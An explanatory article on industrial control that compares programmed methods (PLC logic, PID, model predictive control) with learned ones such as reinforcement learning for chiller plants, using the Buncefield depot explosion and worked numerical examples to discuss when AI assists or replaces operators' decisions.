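# Programmed control and learned AI decisions in industry, and whether AI assists or replaces human judgement

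## What programmed and learned decisions are in a factory

Some factories shape or assemble separate items, such as engines or circuit boards. Others, which engineers call process plants, turn flows of raw material into petrol, cement, fertiliser or milk powder. Both kinds depend on constant small physical decisions, such as how far to open a valve, when to stop a conveyor or how hard to heat a reactor. For decades, machines have carried out most of these decisions by following rules, formulas or models that engineers wrote in advance, which is called programmed control. Human operators watch the running plant, adjust it, and deal with whatever the programs do not cover.

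Learned control is newer in most plants. It responds to a situation using a model that a computer has fitted to data or to the results of trial and error, and it has begun to take over some of the work operators used to do. That raises three questions. Which tasks are hard to program, and why? What happens to people's decisions once a learned system advises them or acts in their place? And where must people stay in charge, however good the machine becomes?

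### Five levels of decision around one tank

In a chemical plant, a tank might sit between two sections, receiving liquid from one and supplying the other. The plant has to keep the tank from running dry, which may burn out the pump below it, and from overflowing. The decisions that affect the level are made at very different speeds.

The fastest decision is the safety trip. When the level in a tank passes a fixed danger mark, a switch shuts the inlet valve without human approval. Engineers call such fixed logic an interlock. Where the danger is serious, they give it separate sensors, logic and valves, used only to bring the plant to a safe state, and call the whole a safety instrumented system. The decision is almost instant, although a large valve can take minutes to close.

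A control loop routinely regulates the level while it is below the danger mark. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares it with a target value, the setpoint, and moves the outlet valve to reduce the difference, or error. This is usually a PID controller, which calculates the correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. This control layer acts within seconds, according to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023).

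Someone or something also has to choose the setpoint, such as 60 per cent full rather than 40. A low level leaves room for a surge from upstream, while a high one keeps the next section supplied if upstream stops. The operator chooses the setpoint in a simple plant, and software does in a more elaborate one. Himmel and colleagues describe an optimiser that calculates the most profitable steady operating point every few hours or days. Beneath it, model predictive control (MPC) uses a process model to predict how the process will behave and choose the best adjustments within limits.

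Planners work over days or weeks to schedule which batch goes into the tank, from which source, and on which day. Decisions about risk and investment are the slowest, and managers make them over months and years. They decide, for example, whether to buy a second tank, how much spare room is enough, and whether the tank may stay in service while its safety switch is broken.

The gaps in speed are deliberate. A fast controller and a slower one above it will interfere with each other unless their time scales are clearly apart, as *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) explains. If the tank's setpoint moved every ten seconds but the loop needed two minutes to settle, the loop would never reach it, and the layer above would make each correction before the last one had taken effect. For example, in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning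 Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) put a simulated chemical plant under the supervision of a language model. The plant's control loops update every 36 seconds. The language model, which can change setpoints, acts on an alarm or at a two-hourly check, never twice within fifteen minutes and at most twelve times in 48 hours.

Engineers' diagrams of this hierarchy sometimes leave out the managers. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, shows four tiers, from field devices such as sensors and valves up to production control. The example of a real tank shows why the managers' level should be included.

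On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, reports failures at every level. No automatic loop controlled how full the tank was. Supervisors watched a gauge and relied on its alarms to know when to act. The gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning, and none of the three alarms sounded because they all depended on its reading. The independent high-level switch, which was the safety trip, did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the vapour exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people.

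The slower decisions had gone wrong earlier. Staff elsewhere controlled two of the three pipelines that fed the depot. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, a 6,000-cubic-metre tank like this one fills from empty in under seven hours instead of about eleven. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the operations manager did not know how often it had stuck. Keeping the tank in use for about three months the year before, with a switch that staff knew to be broken, was a decision about risk, whether or not anyone treated it as one.

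Himmel and colleagues point out that learned models can support or replace existing controls at any layer. Today their role is typically narrower. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive models near the equipment, where they flag anomalies and forecast maintenance, and large language models mostly in the business systems above. Alhazmi's supervisor goes further by changing setpoints in a running plant, though the plant is simulated.

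### What "deterministic" means

Bacidore's *Why Plant Managers Care About Outcomes, Not AI* quotes Cyril Perducat, then chief technology officer of the equipment maker Rockwell Automation, as saying at a 2023 trade event, "Automated systems are programmed, and autonomous systems are learned." A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. Many learned systems meet this definition, so it is wrong to say, as people often do, that programmed systems are deterministic and learned ones are not.

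Suppose an engineer writes this rule for the tank's outlet valve, with both quantities in per cent:

valve opening = 50 + 4 × (level − 60)

At a level of 65 the valve opens to 70, today and next year. Now suppose a computer trains a neural network on a year of records of how good operators set the same valve. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers inside it, until its outputs match the records closely. In a simplified version of the notation that Himmel and colleagues use, the engineer picks a general form *s*, training finds the best weights *w\**, and what remains is an ordinary function of the input *x*:

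S(x) = s(x, w\*)

This function returns the same valve position whenever it receives the same level. With its weights fixed, the network is as deterministic as the rule.

Variation has other sources. CISA notes that engineers usually build randomness into large language models, so the same prompt does not always bring the same reply. Alhazmi samples one reply from the model at each decision. Some learned systems keep training while they run, so their weights change over time. Even a PID controller can look inconsistent to someone watching only the tank level, because it also uses a running total of past errors and may set the valve differently on two occasions when the level reads 65. It is still deterministic, since the running total is part of its input.

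In a factory, engineers specify programmed behaviour, while a computer fits learned behaviour to data. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage reposted by Willison (2025), describes learning as stating an objective and then searching the space of possible programs for one that does well on it. He says written software easily automates what people can specify, while learned software easily automates what they can verify. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* discusses the same distinction. Karpathy adds that the learning system needs an environment where it can start again after a failure, make many attempts and get a score for each. A real tank does not meet the first condition, because operators cannot undo a spill.

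An engineer can check the valve rule by reading it line by line, asking why the multiplier is 4 and not 3, and working out that the valve will be fully open at a level of 72.5. The network's weights can't be read this way, so engineers have to run the network through many situations and check its outputs. CISA advises operators to begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems outside production, and only then try the live plant. Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. A model can also lose accuracy as the plant changes and new readings stop resembling the training data, a problem known as drift.

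Reading the program line by line also has limits, because someone still has to test the buttons and valves. The control screen at Buncefield showed a red emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this.

The boundary between programmed and learned decisions is also not perfectly sharp. Engineers fit a few constants in their physical models to measurements, and Himmel and colleagues describe hybrids that join physical equations to a learned part. An engineer can still inspect a model with five fitted constants, each representing something like a flow coefficient. CISA counts ladder logic, the diagram-like code of conventional industrial controllers, as a form of AI that involves no machine learning, so the label "AI" does not separate learned decisions from programmed ones.

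### Advising, acting and replacing

Suppose a learned system has produced a better setpoint for the tank. In advisory mode, the setpoint appears on the operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to apply it. Rejecting or changing it is called an override. In closed-loop mode, the setpoint goes to the controller without a person approving it.

CISA makes much the same distinction between passive and active systems. A plant can put a passive system's recommendations through its existing procedure for approving changes. Active systems require more caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and the agencies advise limiting active control without a human in the loop.

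A mode describes a single decision, not a whole machine. Alhazmi gives the language model closed-loop authority over setpoints, some prepared procedures and an orderly shutdown, but doesn't let it move a valve directly. He notes that the earlier language-model tools for diagnosing faults in the same simulated plant only gave advice.

Whether AI augments or replaces the operator's work can be judged for a single decision, a task or a job. AI augments a decision when it improves one that a person still makes, and replaces it when it makes one that a person used to make. A task is a group of decisions and actions with one result, such as keeping the tank within limits for a shift. AI replaces a task when no person has to do any of it, and augments it when a person still finishes the work but AI improves or takes over some parts. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do. AI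 replaces a job when too little work remains to pay anyone for, and augments it when the person who holds it gets more or better work done.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the spreadsheet as an example. Before the late 1970s, someone had to recompute a page of figures whenever an assumption changed. The spreadsheet replaced that task outright and made accountants and analysts far more productive.

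In the tank example, too, a closed-loop system that picks the setpoint replaces the operator's decision about it. The operator still arranges deliveries, answers alarms and sends for the maintenance crew, with more time for each, so the system assists the person who holds the job. But if the plant then finds that three operators can do the work of four, the system has replaced one person and assisted the other three. Perducat, speaking for a company that sells such systems, also told his audience that "this is about augmenting people", as Bacidore reports. That claim can be judged true or false only once someone specifies whether it concerns a decision, a task or the number of people employed.

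### Prediction and judgement

Machine learning, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue, is a technology of prediction, and cheaper prediction sometimes automates a decision and sometimes improves one that a person makes. Prediction in their sense uses the information at hand to produce information one lacks, such as the chance that tonight's delivery will overfill the tank. Judgement means working out what each outcome is worth. In the 2019 paper Agrawal and colleagues write a decision as the choice of the action *x* with the highest expected payoff:

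max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Here θ is the unknown state of the world (the tank will overfill, or it will not), *s* is the prediction, F gives the probability of each state given the prediction, and u is the payoff of taking action *x* in state θ. Better prediction makes F more precise, while judgement supplies u. The paper's example is a bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent. A fraud score gives the probability of fraud, but the bank also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief.

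The same prediction can justify different decisions depending on u, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that stopping the pipeline costs £20,000, and that the system predicts a 1 per cent chance of a spill if the delivery continues. If a spill would cost £1 million, the expected loss from continuing is £10,000, and the delivery should go on. If a spill would cost £10 million, the expected loss is £100,000, and someone should stop the pipeline. At Buncefield, according to the COMAH Competent Authority, staff understood that two of the pipelines had priority, for fear of a financial penalty if anyone slowed or stopped them. That was a judgement about payoffs, and it favoured continuing the petrol deliveries.

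In ordinary speech, people use "judgement" more loosely, to include prediction. When colleagues praise an operator's judgement because she can hear that a pump is about to fail, they are praising a prediction that a learned system with a vibration sensor may eventually make as well as she does. Better prediction could therefore replace much of what people call human judgement in a control room. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that better prediction raises the returns to some types of judgement in the narrow sense and lowers the returns to others. It also shows that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have made the decision better.

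People can also make a judgement in advance. Once managers have agreed what a spill would cost, engineers can write the figure into an optimiser, which then applies it to every later decision without further human input. Alhazmi's instructions to the language model rank process safety first, followed by the equipment, keeping the plant running, product quality and economics, an order that a person decided once, before the plant started.

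Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model that only humans can do this part, because AI could not infer people's payoffs beyond rudimentary experiments. That assumption was reasonable in 2019 but is weaker now that a language model will produce a plausible ranking of plant outcomes on request. This doesn't settle whether a plant should act on such a ranking, since its workers and neighbours would suffer much of the harm from a spill and may not have agreed to it.

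## How programmed control works and why some tasks resist it

Managers decide what a spill would cost or how full the tank should be. Programmed control can then move the valve, mostly by one of three methods: on-off logic in a programmable logic controller (PLC), which is an industrial computer; a PID controller; or model predictive control (MPC). The limits of each method, and the reasons for them, determine which tasks are left for operators and learned control.

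### On-off logic in a PLC

Until the late 1960s, engineers built on-off logic out of relays, which are electrically operated switches, and had to rewire a cabinet of them to change the logic. General Motors asked for an electronic replacement in 1968, and the Massachusetts firm Bedford Associates built the first programmable logic controller (PLC) a year later. Engineers could then change the logic by loading a new program. Many still write these programs in ladder logic, which looks like the old relay wiring diagrams.

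A PLC repeats three steps for as long as it runs. First, it reads its inputs by copying the state of every switch, button and sensor into memory. It runs the program from top to bottom using those copies. Then it writes its outputs, sending the results to valves, motors and lamps. One cycle typically takes tens of milliseconds.

An interlock for the tank in the previous section needs only three lines:

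IF level switch = HIGH, THEN trip = ON

IF reset button = PRESSED AND level switch = NORMAL, THEN trip = OFF

inlet valve = OPEN only if operator's request = OPEN AND trip = OFF

When the liquid reaches the switch, the first line turns the trip on and the third closes the valve, whatever the operator has requested. The trip stays on after the level falls, because only the second line can turn it off, and only when somebody presses a button. The engineer wrote the program this way so that a person would find out what had happened before the tank started filling again.

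Suppose a cycle takes 20 milliseconds and the level reaches the switch just after the PLC has read its inputs. The PLC detects the change on the next cycle and sends the command to close at the end of that cycle, about 40 milliseconds after the event. At the final Buncefield flow of 900 cubic metres an hour, ten litres would enter in that time. If the valve then took two minutes to close, up to 30 cubic metres more could enter. The computer is rarely the slow part, and engineers place the switch low enough to leave room for the liquid that enters while the valve closes.

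The three lines work every time, provided the switch works. They don't cover a failed switch, and a PLC does nothing about a condition that its program leaves out. To catch a stuck gauge like the one at Buncefield, an engineer could add a line that sounds an alarm if the pipeline is delivering and the level reading has not moved for ten minutes. A working alarm of this kind would have given the supervisors there more than two hours' warning. This rule needs no learning, but somebody has to think of it beforehand.

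### The PID formula

Below the danger mark the tank needs a graduated response, and a PID controller calculates one from three terms:

correction = Kp × e + Ki × (accumulated e) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

Here *e* is the error, and Kp, Ki and Kd are constants, called gains, that an engineer chooses. According to *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (Ma and Zhang, 2025), more than 95 per cent of the control loops in process plants use this formula or part of it.

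Suppose the setpoint is 60 per cent and the level is 64 per cent. The controller operates the outlet valve, so a level above the setpoint is a positive error, and *e* is 4. The error has averaged 3 over the last ten minutes, so the accumulated error is 30. With Kp at 2, Ki at 0.1 and no derivative term, the correction is 2 × 4 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 + 3 = 11. The outlet valve opens 11 percentage points beyond its usual position.

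The accumulated term is needed because the first term alone can't return the level to 60 after a lasting change in inflow. Suppose the inflow has risen permanently and the outlet has to stay 11 points further open to match it. A controller with only the first term supplies those 11 points when the error is 5.5, so the level would settle at 65.5. The accumulated error keeps growing for as long as the level is too high. Once it reaches 110, it supplies all 11 points by itself, and the level can stay at 60 with no error.

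The derivative term eases the valve back early. If Kd were 3 and the level were already falling by one point a minute, the term would reduce the correction by 3, to 8. Engineers often omit it because a noisy sensor makes the measured rate of change erratic.

The formula does not describe the tank. It contains no volume, pump curve or list of possible faults. When the level rises, the controller opens the valve further whether the inflow has increased or sludge has partly blocked the outlet, and it needs no information about which has happened.

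A PID controller acts only after an error has appeared. It handles one measurement and one valve, and two loops can disturb each other. In a distillation column, for example, more steam at the bottom also warms the top, and when the loop at the top responds, it upsets the bottom again. Gains that suit one production rate may make the level swing up and down at another.

### Model predictive control

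MPC deals with the first two of these limits by adding a model of the process. At each step the controller takes the current measurements and uses the model to predict what would follow from various sequences of moves over, say, the next half hour. An optimiser then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. For the tank, the cost might be

J = Σ w × (level − 60)² + Σ v × (change in valve position)²

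summed over every step of the half hour, with the conditions that the level never exceeds 80 and the valve stays between 0 and 100. The weights *w* and *v* express how much a wrong level matters compared with working the valve hard, and a person has to choose them. The controller carries out only the first move in the winning sequence, measures again and repeats the whole calculation, so that a wrong prediction does limited harm.

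Prediction helps a controller prepare for a surge. Suppose an upstream unit will release liquid 20 minutes from now, raising the tank's level by three points a minute for ten minutes, even with the outlet fully open. A PID controller holds the level at 60 until the surge arrives, so the tank ends up at 90. MPC predicts this and calculates that the level must be at 50 or lower when the surge begins. If the outlet can lower the level by one point a minute, MPC starts draining the tank at least ten minutes before the surge. It needs notice of the surge from an upstream flow meter or the schedule.

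The same calculation can handle many variables. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used MPC since the 1980s, usually to adjust the setpoints of the PID controllers underneath. With five settings to adjust and eight measurements to keep within limits, the model holds up to forty responses, one for the effect of each setting on each measurement. The optimiser takes all of these effects into account together, so the controls at the two ends of the distillation column no longer work against each other.

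The hard part is getting those forty responses and keeping them accurate. Engineers fit most of the responses to data from step tests rather than deriving them from physics. In a step test, they deliberately raise or lower a setting and record what happens. *Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) explains that these tests are unpopular at plants because they disturb the running process, which operators have to watch until the test is over. If each of five settings needed four steps, and the plant took three hours to settle after each step, the test would take 60 hours.

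Over time the plant changes and the model no longer fits it. The same paper calls this gap model-plant mismatch and treats refitting the model as an essential part of maintaining MPC. It proposes correcting the old model for the mismatch without a new test, so that the plant can go longer between tests. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) says that even a well-designed MPC controller may lose performance after unexpected changes, and proposes monitoring for the loss and responding in two stages. The first stage adjusts the controller's cost function and limits, which is quick. The second refits the model, and is used only if the first fails.

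### Why some tasks resist programming

On-off logic, PID and MPC all require a person to write something down, whether a condition, a gain or the form of a model. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, an economist's account of which work computers had taken over, named this Polanyi's paradox and applied it to automation. He argued that a computer follows a procedure laid out by a programmer, who must first understand every step of the task. Autor calls a payroll calculation routine, meaning that rules can cover all of it, because people can state every step. But people break an egg on the edge of a bowl, or name a bird from a glimpse, by rules that they follow without knowing them, so no programmer can write those rules down.

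Industrial plants have such tasks too. For example, an operator might slow a grinding mill because it sounds overloaded. If an engineer asks her for the rule, she gives one that works on most days but leaves out part of what she was responding to.

Perception raises a different difficulty. The interlock starts from a switch that is either on or off, but there is no such switch for a cracked casting or a bracket lying face down. A camera supplies perhaps a million brightness values, none of which means much alone. Autor gives the example of an engineer trying to write rules for recognising a chair, which any schoolchild can do without being able to state the rule. Rules that require legs, arms, a seat and a back miss every chair without arms, but making the arms and back optional lets in tables.

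The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that a one-year-old's perception and mobility were difficult or impossible for them. People now call this Moravec's paradox. According to Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at marking out the cats in a photograph only in the 2010s. Autor regards Moravec's paradox as the same phenomenon as Polanyi's and prefers Polanyi's version because it also explains why some tasks are easy for computers. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit tools, so the rules were already written down, whereas sight and balance evolved and nobody ever had to spell them out. Distinguishing the two paradoxes is still useful in a factory, because a new sensor can sometimes remove a perception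 problem quickly.

Moravec's paradox is less well supported as a law than its fame suggests because, as Narayanan (2026) points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out those two groups is bound to make it look as though tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Narayanan adds that object recognition, once a standard example of the paradox, improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013 through deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), and that the main ideas behind deep learning were largely in place before Moravec's book appeared. The history supports the narrower claim that hand-written rules failed at object recognition for decades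 and that the advance came from learning.

A process with 12 settings, each with 10 possible levels, has 10¹² combinations. At one trial a minute, testing them all would take about 1.9 million years. Adjusting one setting at a time takes only 120 trials, but it is certain to find the best combination only if the settings do not affect one another, and in real processes they often do. A hotter reactor may spoil the product at the present feed rate but improve it at a faster one, so an operator who tests temperature alone would conclude that hotter is worse. This suggests that no engineer could write a rule for every combination, and that experienced operators settle for a few they know to be safe.

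The last difficulty is drift. Catalysts lose activity, deposits build up inside heat exchangers, and a new supplier's ore grinds differently from the old one's. A rule that was right when the plant opened can be wrong two years later even if no one has changed it. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022) gives evidence from inferential sensors, programs that use temperatures and flows to estimate something slow to measure, such as product purity. In a 2010 survey of Japanese industry, over 90 per cent of these programs used simple linear methods, and users reported that their most pressing problem was maintaining the models, not their accuracy. According to the paper, plant staff would typically accept a slightly less accurate model that lasts longer.

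### Simplifying the surroundings or learning from examples

Autor describes two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody knows. In the first, which he calls environmental control, engineers change the surroundings so that the task no longer requires those rules. In the second, they have a machine infer the rules from examples.

His clearest example of environmental control is windscreen fitting. Robots in car factories fit windscreens to new cars, but when a stone breaks one later, a repair company sends a technician. The robots can do the job because the same frame arrives in the same place on the assembly line, clean and undamaged. The technician has to remove broken glass and prepare a used frame before fitting the replacement, and in 2014 no robot could adapt well enough to do that.

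Roads are an older case. Cars run well only on smooth, hard surfaces, which almost never occur in nature, so people built roads. Autor cites an estimate that roads, car parks and similar surfaces cover 43,000 square miles of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, roughly the area of Ohio.

He also describes warehouses that use equipment from Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Workers in an ordinary warehouse walk and climb among the shelves to find each item. In a Kiva warehouse, the shelves stand in uniform racks, and low motorised robots drive underneath, lift a rack slightly and carry it to a worker. Software controls where every rack goes, and a laser pointer shows the worker which object to take. Workers do all the stocking and packing, which require eyes and fingers, so the robots only have to move racks across a level floor, a task engineers can program.

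In 2014, even Google's self-driving car depended on this kind of preparation. People had mapped the exact positions of roads, signals and signs in detail, and the car compared its sensor readings with these maps. It braked and steered around obstacles by itself, but if the road differed from the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, it handed control to the person inside. Autor compares it to a train on invisible tracks. That description is now out of date, as Narayanan reports that self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers.

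Autor also uses the chair to explain learning from examples. Instead of writing rules that define a chair, engineers collect a very large set of pictures that people have labelled, and a program works out statistically which features make an object likely to be a chair. It can then classify chairs that were not in the set. Autor was cautious about the results. IBM's Watson, a computer that beat champion players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. A Google project used 16,000 processors to find cats in YouTube images, but one image it identified as a cat appears to show a pair of coffee cups.

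Erdil's dates show that those examples are a poor guide to recognition today. Autor also reports a doubt that is harder to dismiss, namely that machine learning may get things right on average but miss the exceptions that matter most. How serious that is depends on the task. An inspection system that checks 10,000 parts a day and is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes ten mistakes a day. That may be acceptable for scratched door handles but not for brake discs, where the plant would want a second check.

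### How far the argument holds

The argument from numbers fails because a program does not need a separate entry for every situation. The PID formula covers every possible level with three constants. For the process with 12 settings, an engineer could fit an equation in which yield depends on each setting, on its square and on the product of every pair. That equation has 91 constants, which a few hundred well-chosen trials could estimate. The engineer does not have to test all 10¹² combinations if the yield changes smoothly from one to the next, as it does in much of ordinary processing. MPC also avoids listing every possible plan, because its optimiser moves step by step towards a better one.

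The remaining argument is about the model. If the chemistry is poorly understood, or if the process responds quite differently at low and high temperatures, a simple equation will be inaccurate, and a better one may be too expensive to build or too slow to solve between adjustments. Ma and Zhang give a similar reason for turning to data: in complex processes, the variables affect one another strongly, and engineers struggle to estimate the constants and suppress disturbances. These difficulties support using learned control in such processes, but having many settings is not enough by itself to justify it.

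Tacit knowledge does not always prevent a task from being programmed, because a machine can get the result without copying the person. The accumulated-error term can hold a tank steady all night, though no engineer ever extracted the operator's feel for doing so. A worker who packs boxes may know by their heft which ones are short without being able to say how, but a scale and one line of logic will catch them. A meter on the mill's motor may similarly replace the operator's ear, if the power drawn shows overloading as reliably as the sound does. Autor himself uses Kiva to show that engineers can sometimes redesign the work so that it hardly needs the human skill. Polanyi's paradox rules out writing down what the operator knows, but the task can still be programmed wherever some measurable quantity carries the same information.

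The argument from perception is also weaker in factories, because they are designed to reduce variation. If a feeder turns every bracket the same way up, the machine does not need to recognise one lying face down. This works best when a plant makes one product in large numbers, because the cost of the feeder is spread over millions of brackets. It works badly for workshops that make fifty of each part, for recycling and repair, where damage makes every item different, and for crops. Such work needs either a person or a machine with a vision system.

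Operators still do some tasks only because automating them would cost too much. Suppose an operator spends ten minutes a day resetting a line for a new product. Over 240 working days that is 40 hours, or £1,200 at £30 an hour. If an engineer would charge £40,000 to study the job, write the program and test it, the savings would take 33 years to repay that. An observer may conclude that the operator still does the job because it needs human judgement, when the reason is the cost of automating it. Autor cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Engineers' time has not become cheaper at anything like that rate, and it now makes up most of the price of automation. AI that writes control programs could lower that price and so lead to more programmed control.

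Learned control has its own requirements, including a goal that somebody has specified. Ma and Zhang used reinforcement learning to train a system to adjust the three PID gains while the controller runs, and they had to write the reward by hand. The reward subtracts points when the squared error grows and when the error is large, and adds a bonus when the error falls below 0.05. They also gave the system a prior model of the process to predict the results of its choices several steps ahead. An engineer who cannot say what a good outcome is will have as much trouble writing a reward as writing a control rule. Training a system to copy good operators avoids the need for a reward, but somebody must then decide which operators are good, and the system may learn their habits as well as their skill.

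A learned controller also needs data that show the effects it has to learn. A well-run plant is a poor source of such data because its operators keep conditions constant. If the temperature has stayed between 348 and 352 degrees for five years, the records show almost nothing about how the plant behaves at 370. MPC engineers therefore carry out step tests, and a learned controller that has to discover the same effects needs similar disturbances or a good simulation. A system also cannot learn to recognise an overloaded mill by its sound if the records contain no sound.

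Drift is a problem for both kinds of control. A learned model trained on last year's ore is out of date for the same reason as last year's MPC model, and the survey of inferential sensors suggests that keeping it current will take more effort than building it accurately. A system that keeps training while it runs could follow the change, but by June the engineers would be responsible for a different system from the one they tested in March. *Data Quality Over Quantity* adds that staff in a safety-critical plant must be able to interpret a model to trust and maintain it, which favours a small model whose constants they can read.

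### Which tasks are left

The case for learning is strongest where a machine has to recognise something that varies and the plant can't afford to remove the variation. Examples include grasping mixed parts from a bin, finding flaws in castings and sorting waste. Hand-written rules did badly at such tasks for decades, and more engineering hours would probably not have helped.

In a second group of processes, the variables interact in ways that engineers can't model well at a reasonable cost. This group includes some reactors and furnaces, particularly those fed with natural raw materials. A learned controller's advantage on these processes varies in size and can disappear. Comparing it with an old MPC controller is fair only if someone has recently refitted the MPC model, because refitting alone might have produced part of the gain.

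An operator's tacit skill justifies using a learned system only when the operator responds to something that sensors can record but nobody can turn into a rule, such as the colour and shape of a flame. If no sensor records the cue, the operator keeps the task. Programmed control can take over if a simple instrument captures the cue.

None of these difficulties arise in holding a level, stopping a pump, running a fixed sequence or keeping a well-understood column within its limits. Where people still do these tasks by hand, it is mostly because of cost or because nobody has looked at the job for years. Before buying a learned system for one of these tasks, a plant should price a better sensor, a feeder or a week of step tests.

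## How learned controllers run cooling systems and chemical plants

Cooling plants and distillation columns both have many interacting variables, and an accurate model of either is expensive to build. Engineers have tried learned control on both, and a few of the systems have run real equipment for months or years. Most of the systems use reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding actions that lead to good results.

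### State, action, reward and constraint

To use reinforcement learning, engineers first describe the control problem in four parts. The state is what the controller can measure at a given moment, such as the level in a tank and the flow into it. The action is what the controller can change, such as the position of the outlet valve. The reward is a number calculated after each step, using a formula the engineers wrote, that is high when the step went well. Constraints are limits that apply regardless of the reward, such as a maximum tank level. Training then searches for a good policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.

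*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) uses a small reactor as an example. Its state is a temperature and a concentration, each low, medium or high. If both are medium and the controller turns up the coolant, the temperature falls to low nine times in ten, and otherwise a disturbance keeps it at medium. The controller doesn't need to be given these odds, because it learns by trying actions in each state which ones lead to the target with the lowest total penalty. The resulting policy also covers states the reactor enters by accident, which a fixed sequence of moves would not.

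An action can have effects long after the step in which the controller takes it, so training adds up the rewards over many steps. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cooling controller that DeepMind and Google built and tested with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building control systems. Slightly simplified, their problem is

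maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to x ≤ aₜ ≤ y and c(sₜ, sₜ₊₁, …) ≤ u

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step *t*, and E is the average over chance events such as the weather. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The action aₜ must stay between the limits x and y. The function c computes a quantity from the coming states, such as the highest water temperature in the next few steps, and u is the limit on that quantity.

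To illustrate the effect of γ with invented numbers, suppose the reward is minus the energy used. One setting uses 100 units now and 100 in the next step, while another uses 110 now and 80 in the next. With γ at 0.9, the first scores −100 − 90 = −190 and the second scores −110 − 72 = −182, so the second is better. With γ at 0, only the present step counts, so the first is better.

Limits on a controller's actions are easier to keep than limits on their results. A program can guarantee that every action is within range, but the controller can only predict the water temperature ten minutes from now. Bloor and colleagues warn that a common form of constrained reinforcement learning keeps to its limits only on average, which is not enough for most engineering systems. For example, a tank that is 70 per cent full half the time and 90 per cent full the other half meets an average limit of 80 per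 cent, even though it is too full half the time.

MPC also minimises a total cost within limits, but it needs a process model, whereas reinforcement learning can work from experience alone. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because MPC would have required creating, validating and maintaining a detailed physical model for each building. However, Bloor and colleagues point out that the standard forms of reinforcement learning do not guarantee that a process will remain stable, or that it will return to its setpoint without a lasting error, as it does under a PID controller with an accumulated-error term.

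### One decision in a chiller plant

Large buildings often cool their air with water chilled by machines called chillers, which work like refrigerators. A second loop of water carries heat from the chillers to outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation removes it. At the two sites in the experiment, Trane's written rules determined which machines ran and what setpoints each one used. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over these decisions. Ordinary control loops in the equipment still brought it to each setpoint.

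BCOOLER made a decision every five minutes using 50 measurements of temperatures, flows and equipment status, which engineers had picked from the 176 available. Each decision consisted of 12 actions. At one site, these included a water temperature for each of three chillers, between 40 and 52°F (about 4 to 11°C), the number of cooling towers running, the number of pumps, and the flow of water to the towers.

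First, a program listed candidate decisions. Even four possible values for each adjustable quantity would give about ten million combinations. While building the list, the program dropped those that broke a limit on the actions, leaving about 100,000. Most were close to the current settings, and a few were further away in case a large change was worthwhile.

Ten neural networks then each evaluated every candidate by predicting how much power the plant would use over the next 15 minutes and how high or low each measurement that had a limit would go. The networks had the same design but started training from different random weights. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations unlike their training data, so the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain they are.

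The program next removed the candidates that looked likely to break a limit on the measurements, adding the spread to each prediction as a safety margin. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F. A candidate with a predicted peak of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5°F counts as 44.7°F and stays on the list. If the predicted peak is 44.7°F with the same spread, it counts as 45.2°F and the program discards the candidate.

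Suppose two candidates are left for the final choice. Candidate A has a predicted power use of 300 kilowatts with a spread of 5, and candidate B has 296 with a spread of 15. In 95 per cent of decisions, the program added the spread to the prediction and chose the lowest total, which here is A, at 305 against 311. In the other 5 per cent, or about 14 of the 288 decisions each day, it subtracted the spread, which gives B the lower total, 281 against 295. It then chose at random, with better odds for lower totals. These random choices were experiments that produced data about settings for which the networks' predictions were uncertain. The networks were retrained each day on all the data collected so far.

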